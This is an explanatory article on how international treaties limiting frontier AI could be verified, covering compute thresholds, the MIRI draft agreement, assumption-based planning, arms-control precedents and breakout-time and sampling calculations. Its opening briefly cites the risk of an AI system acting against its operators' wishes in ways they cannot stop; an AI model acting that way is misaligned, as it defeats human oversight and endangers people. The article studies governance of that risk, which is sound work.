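# Verification and state control: what proposed international AI treaties assume

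## What an AI treaty has to take for granted

Under an international AI treaty, states would bind themselves and the companies on their territory to limits on how anyone builds or runs the most capable AI systems, known as frontier AI. Proposals range from compulsory safety tests before release to a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. The proposals mostly cite the same two dangers. A frontier system might help a terrorist group make a biological weapon, or it might act against its operators' wishes in ways they cannot stop. Competition makes both dangers worse. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) argues that nations in a race may not have time to develop safeguards carefully or to test them.

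World leaders at the United Nations called in September 2026 for restraint in the race to superintelligence. In *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls but said the situation needs practical solutions. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, the campaigner Miotti (2026) asked governments to ban superintelligence now instead of waiting for another "warning shot".

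As of December 2026, no binding treaty limits the training of frontier AI. The closest thing to one is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It needs five ratifications to take effect. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page lists 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union in May 2026.

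### Why a state wants to check its rivals

A state that slows its own AI development gives up some progress whatever its rivals do, and may gain little safety unless they slow down too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, gives the example of an AI system that would make weapons of mass destruction easier for terrorists to obtain if its developers were careless. If only one state takes care, terrorists can still turn to a carelessly developed system in another state, and the careful state has weakened its own industry for little benefit. Baker and colleagues also describe legislators in the United States and China who seemed, by 2025, to be retreating from stricter domestic rules for fear of falling behind the other country.

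In *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, Manheim (2026) points out that if a state could build a superintelligence and keep it roughly aligned with human values, it would gain a tremendous advantage by breaking a treaty, so any agreement is open to defection. He proposes a public agreement to punish defectors by more than they gained. That might help, but the threat deters only a state that expects to be caught while punishment is still possible.

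*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification as any tool or process that makes one party more confident that another is complying, usually because it would expose a violation. Wasil and colleagues add that the warning should be reliable and come before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage. Baker and colleagues cite the cooperation that followed the Cuban Missile Crisis as an example of rivals accepting mutual restraint, but they think that even after a comparable scare over AI, states might cooperate only if they could check each other's compliance.

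The literature on verification uses two terms from computer security. The prover, which may be a government or a company, shows that it complies, and the verifier checks. In a treaty between two powers, each would be both prover and verifier, and neither would want to reveal much. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, notes that a prover fears exposing industrial and military secrets. The verifier also has secrets to protect. A test for knowledge of biological weapons may itself contain such knowledge, and a prover who sees the test in advance can train its system to pass. Much of the technical work on verification is therefore about proving a claim without revealing the data behind it.

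Scher and Thiergart concede that, at least in the short term, the United States could control frontier AI through domestic law alone if export controls on chips and very strong security around its models preserved its lead. The case for a treaty rests on the expectation that more than one state will be able to build dangerous AI.

### Compute, the thing a treaty can count

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, together with a program that uses them. Training creates or changes a model by passing enormous amounts of data through it and adjusting the parameters to improve the results. Inference is running a finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Both use compute, the processing power that specialised AI chips supply. Engineers mount each chip with its memory on a circuit board, fit several boards into a server, and wire racks of servers together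 into a cluster. A data centre houses one or more clusters.

The unit of measurement is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run. Wasil and colleagues put the most powerful systems of 2024 at roughly 10²⁵ FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros.

Such figures mean more in hardware. Analysts often measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in a real training run it might manage 40 per cent of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP then takes

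10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds,

which is about 800 years of work for one chip, or a month for ten thousand. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the level above which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would prohibit training, needs a tenth as much: a thousand chips for a month, or a hundred chips for nine or ten months.

A lower limit means inspectors have to look for smaller clusters, and a low enough limit would extend the search to ordinary consumers. Baker and colleagues calculate that 100 high-end gaming processors match 33 H100s, so enforcing a limit of tens of AI chips would require checking that nobody had secretly assembled a hundred gaming processors. They confine their analysis to what they call large-scale use, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months.

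The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, gives the main technical reasons for building a treaty on chips, even though data and algorithms matter too. Frontier training needs huge amounts of compute, and the hardware fills large facilities that are easier to monitor than data or code. Chips are physical, so a supplier can withhold them, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm. Inspectors can also count chips and measure their capabilities. Supply is concentrated, with one company, TSMC, making about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips. These reasons reflect how people build AI at present. A method that trained an equally capable model on a tenth of the chips would weaken several of them.

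### Four claims that must all hold

Treaty proposals assume that states can see what others are training and can make the people under their authority obey. Each assumption breaks into two narrower claims, and the four claims form a chain.

1. States can find the chips. They know where the world's AI chips are, closely enough that nobody could gather a forbidden quantity in secret.
2. States can tell what the chips do. In a cluster they know about, they can distinguish permitted work from a forbidden training run.
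3. States can make their own developers comply. A government that signs can actually stop a company, a university or one of its own agencies from doing what the treaty forbids.
4. No one outside state control can do the forbidden thing. Criminal groups, terrorists and loose networks of volunteers cannot reach the forbidden capability with the chips and published models within their grasp.

Most of the technical writing concerns chips and how they are used. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors locate the chips, rule out facilities that could not support a large training run, and check that the remaining ones are not conducting one. Baker and colleagues divide the task between declared clusters, which owners have reported to the treaty body, and undeclared clusters, which owners have hidden. Their approach, compute accounting, resembles a financial audit. The verifier estimates how many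 chip-hours a declared cluster could have supplied, subtracts the hours spent on verified work, and determines whether the remainder would be enough for a violation. The verifier must also establish that no large undeclared cluster exists, because an audit of the declared ones cannot reveal that.

A chain of this kind does not average out its strengths and weaknesses. Baker and colleagues observe that a prover who wants to avoid getting caught will choose the route with the lowest chance of detection. If the routes open to it carry detection probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, the regime's overall chance of catching it is

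P = min(p₁, p₂, … pₙ).

A hypothetical regime might catch 95 per cent of forbidden runs in declared clusters but only 20 per cent of hidden clusters. A well-informed violator would use a hidden cluster, so the regime would work 20 per cent of the time, and spending more on the declared clusters would not change that. Even this lower figure may overstate the regime's effectiveness, because it leaves out a violator who combines the two routes, using some spare capacity in a declared data centre and some in a hidden one.

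The same reasoning applies to governments and to groups outside their control, but the verification literature is less helpful here. Scher and Thiergart assume that there is substantial political will, that governments play a major role in AI development, and that the attempts to cheat come from well-resourced states. Baker and colleagues allow that the prover may be a government, which "could constrain private companies within its territory". These simplifications are sensible in an engineering study, but a treaty depends on their being true. A government that cannot control its own laboratories will break the treaty without deciding to. Baker and colleagues also acknowledge that frontier AI may not have to run at large scale to be dangerous. In that case, a group with few chips and a copy of a capable model could do serious harm while operating below the scale that inspectors monitor.

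### Assumption-based planning

Assumption-based planning is an established method for handling a plan that rests on claims like these. James Dewar and his colleagues at RAND developed it for the US Army, whose long-range planners had been projecting trends as far as thirty years ahead. Trends predict little in very uncertain times, such as the years around the Soviet collapse, so planners using this method start from an existing plan and identify what has to be true for it to work (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, *Assumption-Based Planning*, 1993).

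Planners begin by listing the plan's assumptions, including unwritten ones. They then pick out those that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force the planners to change or drop the plan, and vulnerable if a plausible event could make it false within the period the plan covers. For each of these assumptions, they set signposts, which are observable events or measurements that show it is weakening or failing. Finally, they choose shaping actions, which protect the assumption, and hedging actions, or hedges, which they take now to limit the damage if it fails anyway.

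Dewar's later book on the method, *Assumption-Based Planning*, uses the example of a Friday dinner at a restaurant. The plan assumes that the car will get the diners there, but the car has been running badly. Taking it to the garage is a shaping action. Asking a neighbour today whether his car would be free on Friday is a hedge. The diners' car stalling on Thursday would be a signpost. For a treaty, paying for better monitoring equipment would be a shaping action, and agreeing in advance what the parties will do if the equipment proves unreliable would be a hedge.

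Hedges are the harder of the two to devise. Dewar and colleagues explain that planners must treat a merely plausible failure as certain, then plan again on that basis. Treaty negotiators have an extra reason to avoid the exercise, because a state that openly prepares for an agreement's collapse can look as if it intends to cause it.

Dewar and colleagues say that a signpost should be unambiguous and should not result from a deliberate attempt to mislead. The second condition is hard to meet under a treaty, because the prover often controls the evidence. A signpost is also distinct from its trigger, the value at which a pre-agreed action starts. Two governments may agree on what to measure and still disagree about the value that should oblige them to act.

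The method's developers acknowledge that it cannot uncover every assumption and does not estimate how likely a plan is to succeed. Dewar admits that nobody can directly count the surprises it has prevented. The evidence in its favour is mostly that planners in the American armed forces, business and higher education have used it, and that a typical application finds at least one or two load-bearing, vulnerable assumptions that the planners had never stated. This is modest support for using the method to judge a treaty, but it is relevant because the claims about domestic control and outside groups are the ones most likely to go unstated.

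For each action, Dewar and colleagues also have planners ask how soon the assumption could fail, how much warning they would get, and how long the action would take to work. The action can wait if the warning would come early enough; otherwise, planners should consider it for the near term. By that test, much of the work on AI verification could not wait for a treaty. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the vast majority of the approaches they surveyed needed years of research and development before use. A government that starts this work only when a signpost appears may therefore have little to install until long after the assumption has failed.

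## Drawing the assumptions out of a treaty text

A treaty lists obligations but seldom states why its drafters expected them to work. Planners easily forget the assumptions they are making, and Dewar traces many of the surprises that hit organisations to assumptions their leaders had forgotten. A reader can recover a treaty's assumptions by taking one rule at a time and writing down what would have to be true for it to serve its purpose.

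A treaty's numerical limits reflect a belief about where danger begins, and its deadlines reflect a belief about how fast officials can work. Its voting rules, which are easy to skip, show who has to agree before anyone can act. Gaps in the text also matter, such as in the draft examined below, where the definition of an AI chip includes a bracketed note that an annex would need to make the definition more precise. The draft therefore does not yet settle what inspectors would count.

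### The rules of the MIRI draft

The fullest draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and Abeyta published in November 2025. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit which holds that superintelligence built with present methods would most likely cause a catastrophe. The agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely.

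Under the draft, a state would report any training run above 10²² FLOP in advance, and the run could start only after on-site American and Chinese inspectors had both approved it in writing. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. A separate ban on post-training would start at 10²³ FLOP. Post-training here includes any further training of a model that predates the treaty. The MIRI team counted between 50 and 100 models that had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A treaty could not stop people from using them, but it might stop anyone from improving them much. The team would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can predict that confidently before training, so the draft uses compute as a proxy.

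Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to sit in a declared facility open to inspectors. This number follows from the training limits. Using low-precision arithmetic at half their peak speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they reach the reporting limit in

10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁵ seconds,

or about a week. They would need a hundred times as long, two years, to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre and monitor what declared clusters do. Owners would have to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors could not verify.

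The draft restricts research that would make training much more efficient, let it run across scattered sites or improve AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. Non-members would get no AI chips or chip-making equipment. If any state or group tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its facilities. The draft treats all unauthorised development beyond the training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so an accuser would not have to prove intent, and the treaty does not need to assume that intent can be proved.

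### What each rule takes for granted

Applying the two tests of assumption-based planning, load-bearing and vulnerable, to the draft's main provisions gives this result:

| Provision | What must be true for it to work | Load-bearing? | Vulnerable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training above 10²⁴ FLOP; approval needed above 10²² | Compute is a fair guide to how dangerous a model will be | Yes | Yes; better algorithms erode it |
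| No post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Existing models stay tolerably safe after smaller changes | Yes | Yes |
| No unmonitored cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | States can find small clusters, including ones that a government hides | Yes, down to roughly 100 chips | Yes, below roughly 1,000 chips |
| Monitoring of chip production | A few firms go on making nearly all AI chips, and Taiwan cooperates | Yes | Less so; a rival supply chain takes years to build |
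| Monitoring of chip use | Inspectors can tell training from inference, or owners will switch chips off | Yes | Yes |
| Limits on research | Governments can stop work that may need few people and ordinary computers | Yes | Yes |
| US-China council | Both governments stay committed and admit inspectors | Yes | Yes |
| Enforcement by sanctions and force | Members act in time, and the target does not start a wider war | Yes | Yes, above all against a nuclear power |
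| Membership open to all states | Nearly every state joins | No; members can deny outsiders chips | Yes |
| Development of chips that report their own use | The technology arrives soon | No; inspectors on site can do the work | Yes |

Taiwan appears in the table because TSMC is based there, but the island's disputed status complicates making it a party to a treaty. The MIRI team notes that Taiwan already admits nuclear inspectors without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and suggests a similar arrangement for chips.

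The treaty text gives states 120 days to locate and consolidate every covered cluster, but the team expects in an appendix that the smallest will take until the second year. It thinks a cluster of 10,000 chips is probably fairly easy to find, is unsure about 1,000, and thinks the search may become quite difficult below 100. By the team's figures, 1,000 H100s could complete a forbidden run in under twelve days, and 100 could complete one in about four months.

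A single hidden run might not matter much. The team set the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP below the level at which it expected models to be dangerous, given the algorithms of 2025, so a cheat who slightly exceeded it would probably not have a superintelligence. This safety margin does much of the work in the draft, and it shrinks as algorithms improve. According to an estimate that the team cites, the compute needed to reach a given capability has fallen about threefold each year. After three more years at that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP would take

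10²⁴ ÷ 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²² FLOP,

which 16 unmonitored H100s could supply in about 27 days. To hold capability at the same level, inspectors would have to monitor clusters smaller than a single H100.

The draft restricts research to stop this drift, so the limits on compute depend on the limits on research. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. A method outside today's approach to AI might need far less still. The team says restricting research is normally a bad idea but sees no way to avoid it. To enforce the restrictions, it proposes interviews with researchers, resident auditors and protection for whistleblowers.

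Under the treaty's voting rule, a challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a suspected site) needs the consensus of the Executive Council. As long as the Council has only two members, each can veto an inspection of its own territory. The treaty therefore assumes that each of the two main rivals will admit inspectors when it is the suspect, or that the other's intelligence services can verify compliance without them. The draft makes some provision for the second case by letting both states keep their own verification programmes and letting a member act against a violator before the Council reviews the action.

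*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, a companion website to a 2025 book on superintelligence, has the same numerical limits but a different council, with fifteen members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. A majority could order an inspection, and no state could block one alone. This version therefore assumes that the United States and China would let other governments outvote them on access to their most sensitive sites. The MIRI draft passes everything to the United States and China, whereas this one keeps information about declared training runs inside a new international agency unless the agency finds a violation, so states would have to trust the agency's judgement.

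Several of the MIRI draft's assumptions would probably fail together. The team acknowledges that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt, so the draft assumes that leaders will have become alarmed. MIRI's *Summary* replies that political will often seems absent until a crisis or near miss produces it. That may be right, but the alarm would also have to last. The team expects whistleblowers to come forward because states would sign such a treaty only amid widespread concern. It also calls the incentive to cheat illusory, since everyone loses a race to superintelligence. A government that believed it could control a superintelligence would have the motive to defect that Manheim describes, and its staff might no longer see a reason to report the violation.

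The exit clause is also demanding. The agreement has no end date. A state may leave on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but during that year it must surrender or disable its covered clusters and chip-making equipment. Other members might be able to force a small state to comply, but it is hard to see who would force the United States or China. The team concedes that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice, and cites North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme under sanctions. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes the 1991 START treaty on strategic nuclear weapons as perhaps the closest precedent. START had a fifteen-year term and a six-month notice period. The Soviet Union collapsed before that term ended, and an agreement with no end date would also have to survive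 changes in who its parties are.

### The warning and the case against waiting

The MIRI team believes its proposal would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence "if implemented today", but warns that advances in AI capabilities or development methods could make it less effective. The conference version of July 2026 repeats the sentence, so "today" there refers to a date eight months later.

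The team set the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP slightly below the training compute of models near the frontier in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took 3 × 10²⁴. By the team's own figures, a threefold yearly gain in training efficiency would let a legal run match that model after about one year. Anyone who adapts the draft in December 2026 should recalculate its limits before copying them.

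The draft's treatment of inference is also dated. It lets people keep running existing models because the models available in August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Drafters would have to recheck this for each new generation. If it stopped being true, inspectors would need to know what the models on every large cluster were being used for, and the team thinks such monitoring might become impossible.

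The case against waiting draws on the same facts. Developers cannot reliably predict when a dangerous capability will appear, so a government that waits for clear evidence may act too late. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, a treaty has to control its use as well as the training of new ones. A model that can automate AI research could also find more efficient algorithms, which would offset the limits on hardware. While governments wait, chips spread, and states may start building large secret data centres, which the team thinks probably did not exist in 2025.

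This is a good argument for tracking chips early and setting cautious limits, but a weaker one for this particular treaty. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines the reasoning of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book on which the MIRI draft builds. It finds that the book argues for the danger much more fully than for the claims that a treaty is the best way to avert it and that states must adopt the treaty now. The MIRI draft supplies some of the missing argument about timing. But if the draft's assumptions weaken every year, signing early gives protection only for a limited period unless the research limits hold.

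### Designing for the worst case

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), deal with uncertain assumptions by supposing the worst at the start. Their Oxford-led report, to which Scher also contributed, makes four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers can train a large model across many scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency, so verification has to reach small sites.
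- Algorithms may improve fast, so that a given amount of compute yields far more capability.
- Armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
- Future treaties may have to regulate even those secret uses in detail, so verification must not expose them.

A design that works under these conditions should still work if actual conditions are easier. But the approach cannot remove every assumption a treaty depends on. Harack and colleagues still expect AI to depend on specialised chips, and note that a treaty might have to restrict the most powerful gaming processors too. Their main schemes also need a neutral data centre that rival states build and guard together, where software can check secret data without either side seeing it. They report that such a facility faces security problems with no publicly known robust solution, and that AI verification depends heavily on whether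 it is feasible.

They then judge how well states could verify different families of agreement, first with present means and then after five years of serious effort:

| Family | Example | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Transfer resources | Sharing AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
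| Pool resources | Joint work towards an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detecting dangerous computations and responding | No | Maybe |
| Regulate data centres | Rules on training and inference | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Rules on autonomous weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The political limits concern misuse, since a state that sends chips abroad has to accept the risk that the recipient will use them against it. Weapons score worst because almost any detail of a weapon's design could help an enemy defeat it, and its owner can change the software after an inspection.

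Harack and colleagues consider rules on data centres, including a cap on frontier training, unverifiable today. They estimate that a crash programme could cover a small number of key data centres in about a year, and that a more robust system would take one to three years of intense effort. The MIRI team, by contrast, thought its treaty could work at once. Much of the disagreement is about what states would tolerate. The MIRI draft would put foreign inspectors in data centres and shut down whatever they cannot check, while Harack and colleagues look for methods that an intelligence agency might accept. The draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, but the MIRI team admits this unequal treatment could make the agreement look unfair. A government that wants a cap immediately would have to accept the intrusion or the shutdowns.

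### Pooling the work, or removing the chips

In a pooled project, states put chips, money and staff into a joint institution. Harack and colleagues rate such projects as verifiable today because members can usually see enough to know that nobody is misusing the resources. They cite the European Coal and Steel Community as an example that touched core national interests. The rating does not cover the most ambitious version, in which only a single international project may build AI that could endanger humanity as a whole. That version requires banning everyone else from building such AI, and states cannot yet verify such a ban.

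Unlike a halt, the single project also requires assuming that its scientists can build the dangerous system safely. The MIRI team rejects joint development for now because nobody knows how to align advanced AI with human values. But it includes a globally monitored project among the possible conditions for lifting its ban, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* lists a global project among the ways to end a period of limits.

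States could also destroy existing AI chips and close the factories that make them, an option the MIRI team considered and rejected. Under this option, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild the necessary infrastructure, and inspectors would no longer have to distinguish training from inference. But inspectors would still have to find the chips, and governments would have to persuade the public to give up every service that runs on them.

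## Setting how much must be detected, and how soon

Any treaty that allows AI chips to exist leaves some chance that a violation will go unnoticed. Harack and colleagues regard every verification tool as imperfect and would combine several to offset one another's weaknesses. Some gaps would remain, so the parties have to decide how large a violation they could tolerate missing, and for how long. The foreword to Allan Krass's 1985 book on verification treats this as a political question, separate from the technical one of what the instruments can do. It adds that arguments about verification often conceal disagreement about whether arms control is desirable at all. Someone who opposes an AI treaty for other reasons can always demand more certainty than any inspector could provide.

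### Nitze's definition

The best-known standard for how much must be detected, and how soon, comes from the debate over the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a whole class of American and Soviet missiles and lasted until 2019. Paul Nitze, President Reagan's arms control adviser, had to persuade the Senate that the United States could verify the treaty. He defined verification as effective if the United States would detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and "deny the other side the benefit of the violation" (quoted in the Arms Control Association's 2008 article *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*).

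A week after the INF Treaty was signed, Nitze admitted in a speech at the National Press Club that the Soviet Union might hide a missile somewhere on its territory (text in the CIA's declassified *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring*, 1988). He said that only inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, offered any hope of ruling that out, and the United States did not want Soviet inspectors to have the same right on American soil. But he said the Soviet Union could not test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain bases for them without the United States noticing. At a Senate hearing the next month, he said that a secret force would be costly and risky to keep and would become steadily less reliable (Belcher, *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, 1988).

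This reasoning applies poorly to AI. A trained model does not deteriorate in storage and needs no bases, and its developers can test it in the building where they trained it. Running it for many users takes a lot of chips, but a state that wanted it for AI research or weapons design might manage with the cluster it already had. The most visible steps, buying the chips and supplying them with power, come before the violation. There may be little to see after training, so an AI verifier has to catch most violations before or during it.

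At the same hearing, Senator Jesse Helms cited Defense Intelligence Agency figures suggesting that the Soviet Union had up to 300 more missiles than the 650 it had declared. Helms said the State Department and the CIA accepted the Soviet number. Nitze replied that the declaration was broadly within the range of American estimates. Inspectors could not settle that dispute by watching the declared missiles being destroyed, and a treaty on chips would probably begin with a similar one.

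### Stricter and looser standards

When the Senate considered the 1991 START treaty, Secretary of State James Baker repeated Nitze's definition and added that verification should also reveal patterns of marginal violations, even if they posed no immediate risk. Ford (2009), in *FMCT Verification*, calls the result the Nitze-Baker standard and considers it the closest thing to an official American test. Baker's addition would be useful in an AI treaty, since a state might test the inspectors with a series of training runs slightly over the limit.

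American intelligence agencies use a statistical measure instead. The Arms Control Association explains that high confidence means detecting 90 per cent of violations, medium confidence 50 per cent and low confidence 10 per cent, whether or not the violations matter militarily. A treaty can therefore do badly by this measure and still meet Nitze's standard, if the missed violations are unimportant.

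Senators fought over this difference in the 1997 debate on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Critics proposed Condition 33, which would have kept the United States out until the president could certify high confidence of detecting one metric ton of illegal chemical agent within a year. A supporter of the convention conceded that a determined country could probably hide a small programme, but said that no president could ever certify this (Congressional Record, 1997). He argued that one ton was the wrong amount to worry about, since Iran and Iraq had used tens of tons a month against each other without changing the course of their war, and Pentagon studies had found that seriously disrupting American logistics in a war would take several hundred to a thousand tons. Another supporter had complained a year earlier that requiring high confidence for a great many violations made the standard impossible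 to meet (Congressional Record, 1996).

The supporters won by 74 votes to 26. Clinton (1997), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, welcomed the vote for a resolution that had 28 conditions and did not include condition 33. But the supporters' argument worked because a small stock of chemical weapons makes little difference on a battlefield. General John Shalikashvili, then the country's senior military officer, had testified that how much was significant depended entirely on the scenario, and that a single ton might have a real political impact if terrorists used it on unprotected people.

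Ford makes a similar point about nuclear weapons. If China has between 200 and 300 of them, secretly acquiring the material for another 30 would not overturn the strategic balance, but in a world that had eliminated nuclear weapons, even one would matter immediately. Cheating on a training cap that keeps rivals roughly level is like adding to an existing arsenal, because the cheater gains a somewhat better model. A ban on superintelligence is more like a ban on all nuclear weapons. If its supporters are right about the danger, a single successful violation could cause the disaster they fear, so they cannot rely on the relaxed standard that got the chemical weapons treaty through the Senate.

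Some experts would adjust the standard to the weapon. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) argued that a treaty covering small, mobile and easily hidden nuclear weapons would need a higher standard than New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia. Such weapons are also the hardest to verify, as small clusters of chips would be. Thielmann (2010), in *New START Verification*, argued that New START needed less elaborate checks than the original START because its limits were simpler, relations had improved and the Americans knew Russian forces better. Both arguments tie the standard to what the treaty limits and how much harm a violation could do, so the standard can change when these do. The Senate's resolution on New START, printed in the Congressional Record (2010), required the president to certify every year that the United States could still monitor Russian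 compliance effectively. An AI treaty would need such a review more than New START did, because better algorithms steadily increase what a hidden cluster can achieve.

### A quantity and a deadline

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, sets goals for how much diverted material inspectors should be able to detect and how soon. The amount, called a significant quantity, is roughly how much material someone would need before the agency cannot rule out that they could make a bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The time limit, called the timeliness goal, is one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor, three months for either material in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. These limits reflect how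 long a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts.

For AI, the obvious counterpart of the significant quantity is the amount of compute, in FLOP, needed to train a forbidden model. Inspectors would try to ensure that no state had that much unexplained compute. The timeliness goal would have to be shorter than the breakout time, which is how long a violator needs to gain the forbidden capability after deciding to violate the treaty.

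A detection threshold is harder to set for AI training than for plutonium. Physics determines how much plutonium a bomb needs, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities. That scale also falls as algorithms improve. Chips, unlike plutonium, are not used up, so even a few can supply any amount of FLOP if they run for long enough. The deadline for detection therefore depends on how many chips a state has.

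### How fast a state could break out

The breakout time for a training run is the FLOP it needs divided by the rate at which the chips supply them:

T = F ÷ (N × s × u)

F is the total FLOP, N the number of chips, s the peak speed of each chip, and u the utilisation, or the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. At 10¹⁵ operations a second and 40 per cent utilisation, 16 H100s would complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit, in

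10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about five years. The same formula gives the other times below, including those for a run a hundred times larger:

| Number of H100s | Run of 10²⁴ FLOP | Run of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |

The MIRI draft's estimate of two years for 16 chips assumes faster arithmetic and higher utilisation than the table does. Those assumptions would divide every time in the table by 2.5, and a cautious verifier should plan for the shorter times. The formula also leaves out the work of preparing data and code, but a state could do much of that in secret before using a monitored chip.

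A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could finish three runs of 10²⁴ FLOP in the 90 days the draft allows between updates to each state's chip register, so inspectors who relied on the register alone would be too late to stop them.

Large declared data centres raise a different problem, because a state could comply for years, then openly expel the inspectors and start a forbidden run. With 100,000 chips, the run would pass the limit in about seven hours, while the draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any covered cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. Even inspectors already in the building could only report the run. Even with perfect, immediate detection, verification would fail Nitze's test unless other governments could respond in time.

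How serious this is depends on how much compute a dangerous training run takes, which is unknown. Because the draft's limit includes a safety margin, a state that had just passed 10²⁴ FLOP might have gained little. If the state used 100,000 H100-equivalents, other states would have about a month to detect a dangerous run of 10²⁶ FLOP, or nearly ten months for one of 10²⁷. These times could be shorter, since the largest data centres had already passed 100,000 H100-equivalents by 2025 and a state could use several at once.

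The MIRI team discusses this objection and is optimistic that strong verification, backed by the political will to enforce the treaty, would stop a rogue state even if the chips remained. The draft gathers chips into declared facilities partly because other states can watch and disable them more easily there. A state that expects to lose its data centres soon after breaking out has less reason to try. The team also thinks attackers could probably shut down a data centre without much collateral damage. This reply is plausible for a small state but much weaker for the United States or China, because disabling their data centres by force would mean attacking a nuclear power, possibly within days.

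The team rejected the option of dismantling the chips and the factories that make them. That option might lengthen the breakout time from hours or weeks to a decade or more, but people would lose the AI services they already use.

A middle course, which the draft does not take, would be to cap each state's total number of working chips. Nuclear treaties offer a precedent. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* explains that New START allowed each side 700 deployed launchers and only 800 in total, so that neither could break out by rapidly deploying a large reserve. For AI, the formula gives the cap needed for a desired warning time. A state that wants a month's warning of a 10²⁶ FLOP run would have to limit its rival to about 100,000 working H100s. A month's warning of a 10²⁴ FLOP run would require a cap of about 1,000, which would end most commercial AI.

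### Deterring secret violations by sampling

A state that cheats in secret gives inspectors more to work with, because it has to avoid getting caught every time. Suppose that a data centre keeps a record of every job its chips perform, and that a share f of these records is false. A random check misses the false ones with probability 1 − f. If inspectors make n checks, the chance that at least one finds a false record is

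P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1 per cent of the records are false, 300 random checks have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one false record. More generally, if a small share f of the records is false, roughly 3 ÷ f checks give the same chance. The number of checks needed hardly depends on the total number of records, so sampling remains practical in a data centre that runs millions of jobs a day.

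In a large data centre, however, the false share can be very small. At 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 H100s supply about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP is only 0.08 per cent of that. If each record covers the same amount of computing, 300 checks a year would have only about a 21 per cent chance of catching the run. A 95 per cent chance would take about 3,800 checks, or ten a day. If the violator did the whole run in seven hours, about three of those checks would fall within it, and inspectors would need their results almost at once. If the violator spread the run over the year, inspectors would have about an even chance of a first hit within three months.

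These figures depend on inspectors recognising any false record they look at, and on the owner being unable to predict or alter the sample. They also depend on every job leaving a record, but work on a hidden cluster leaves none.

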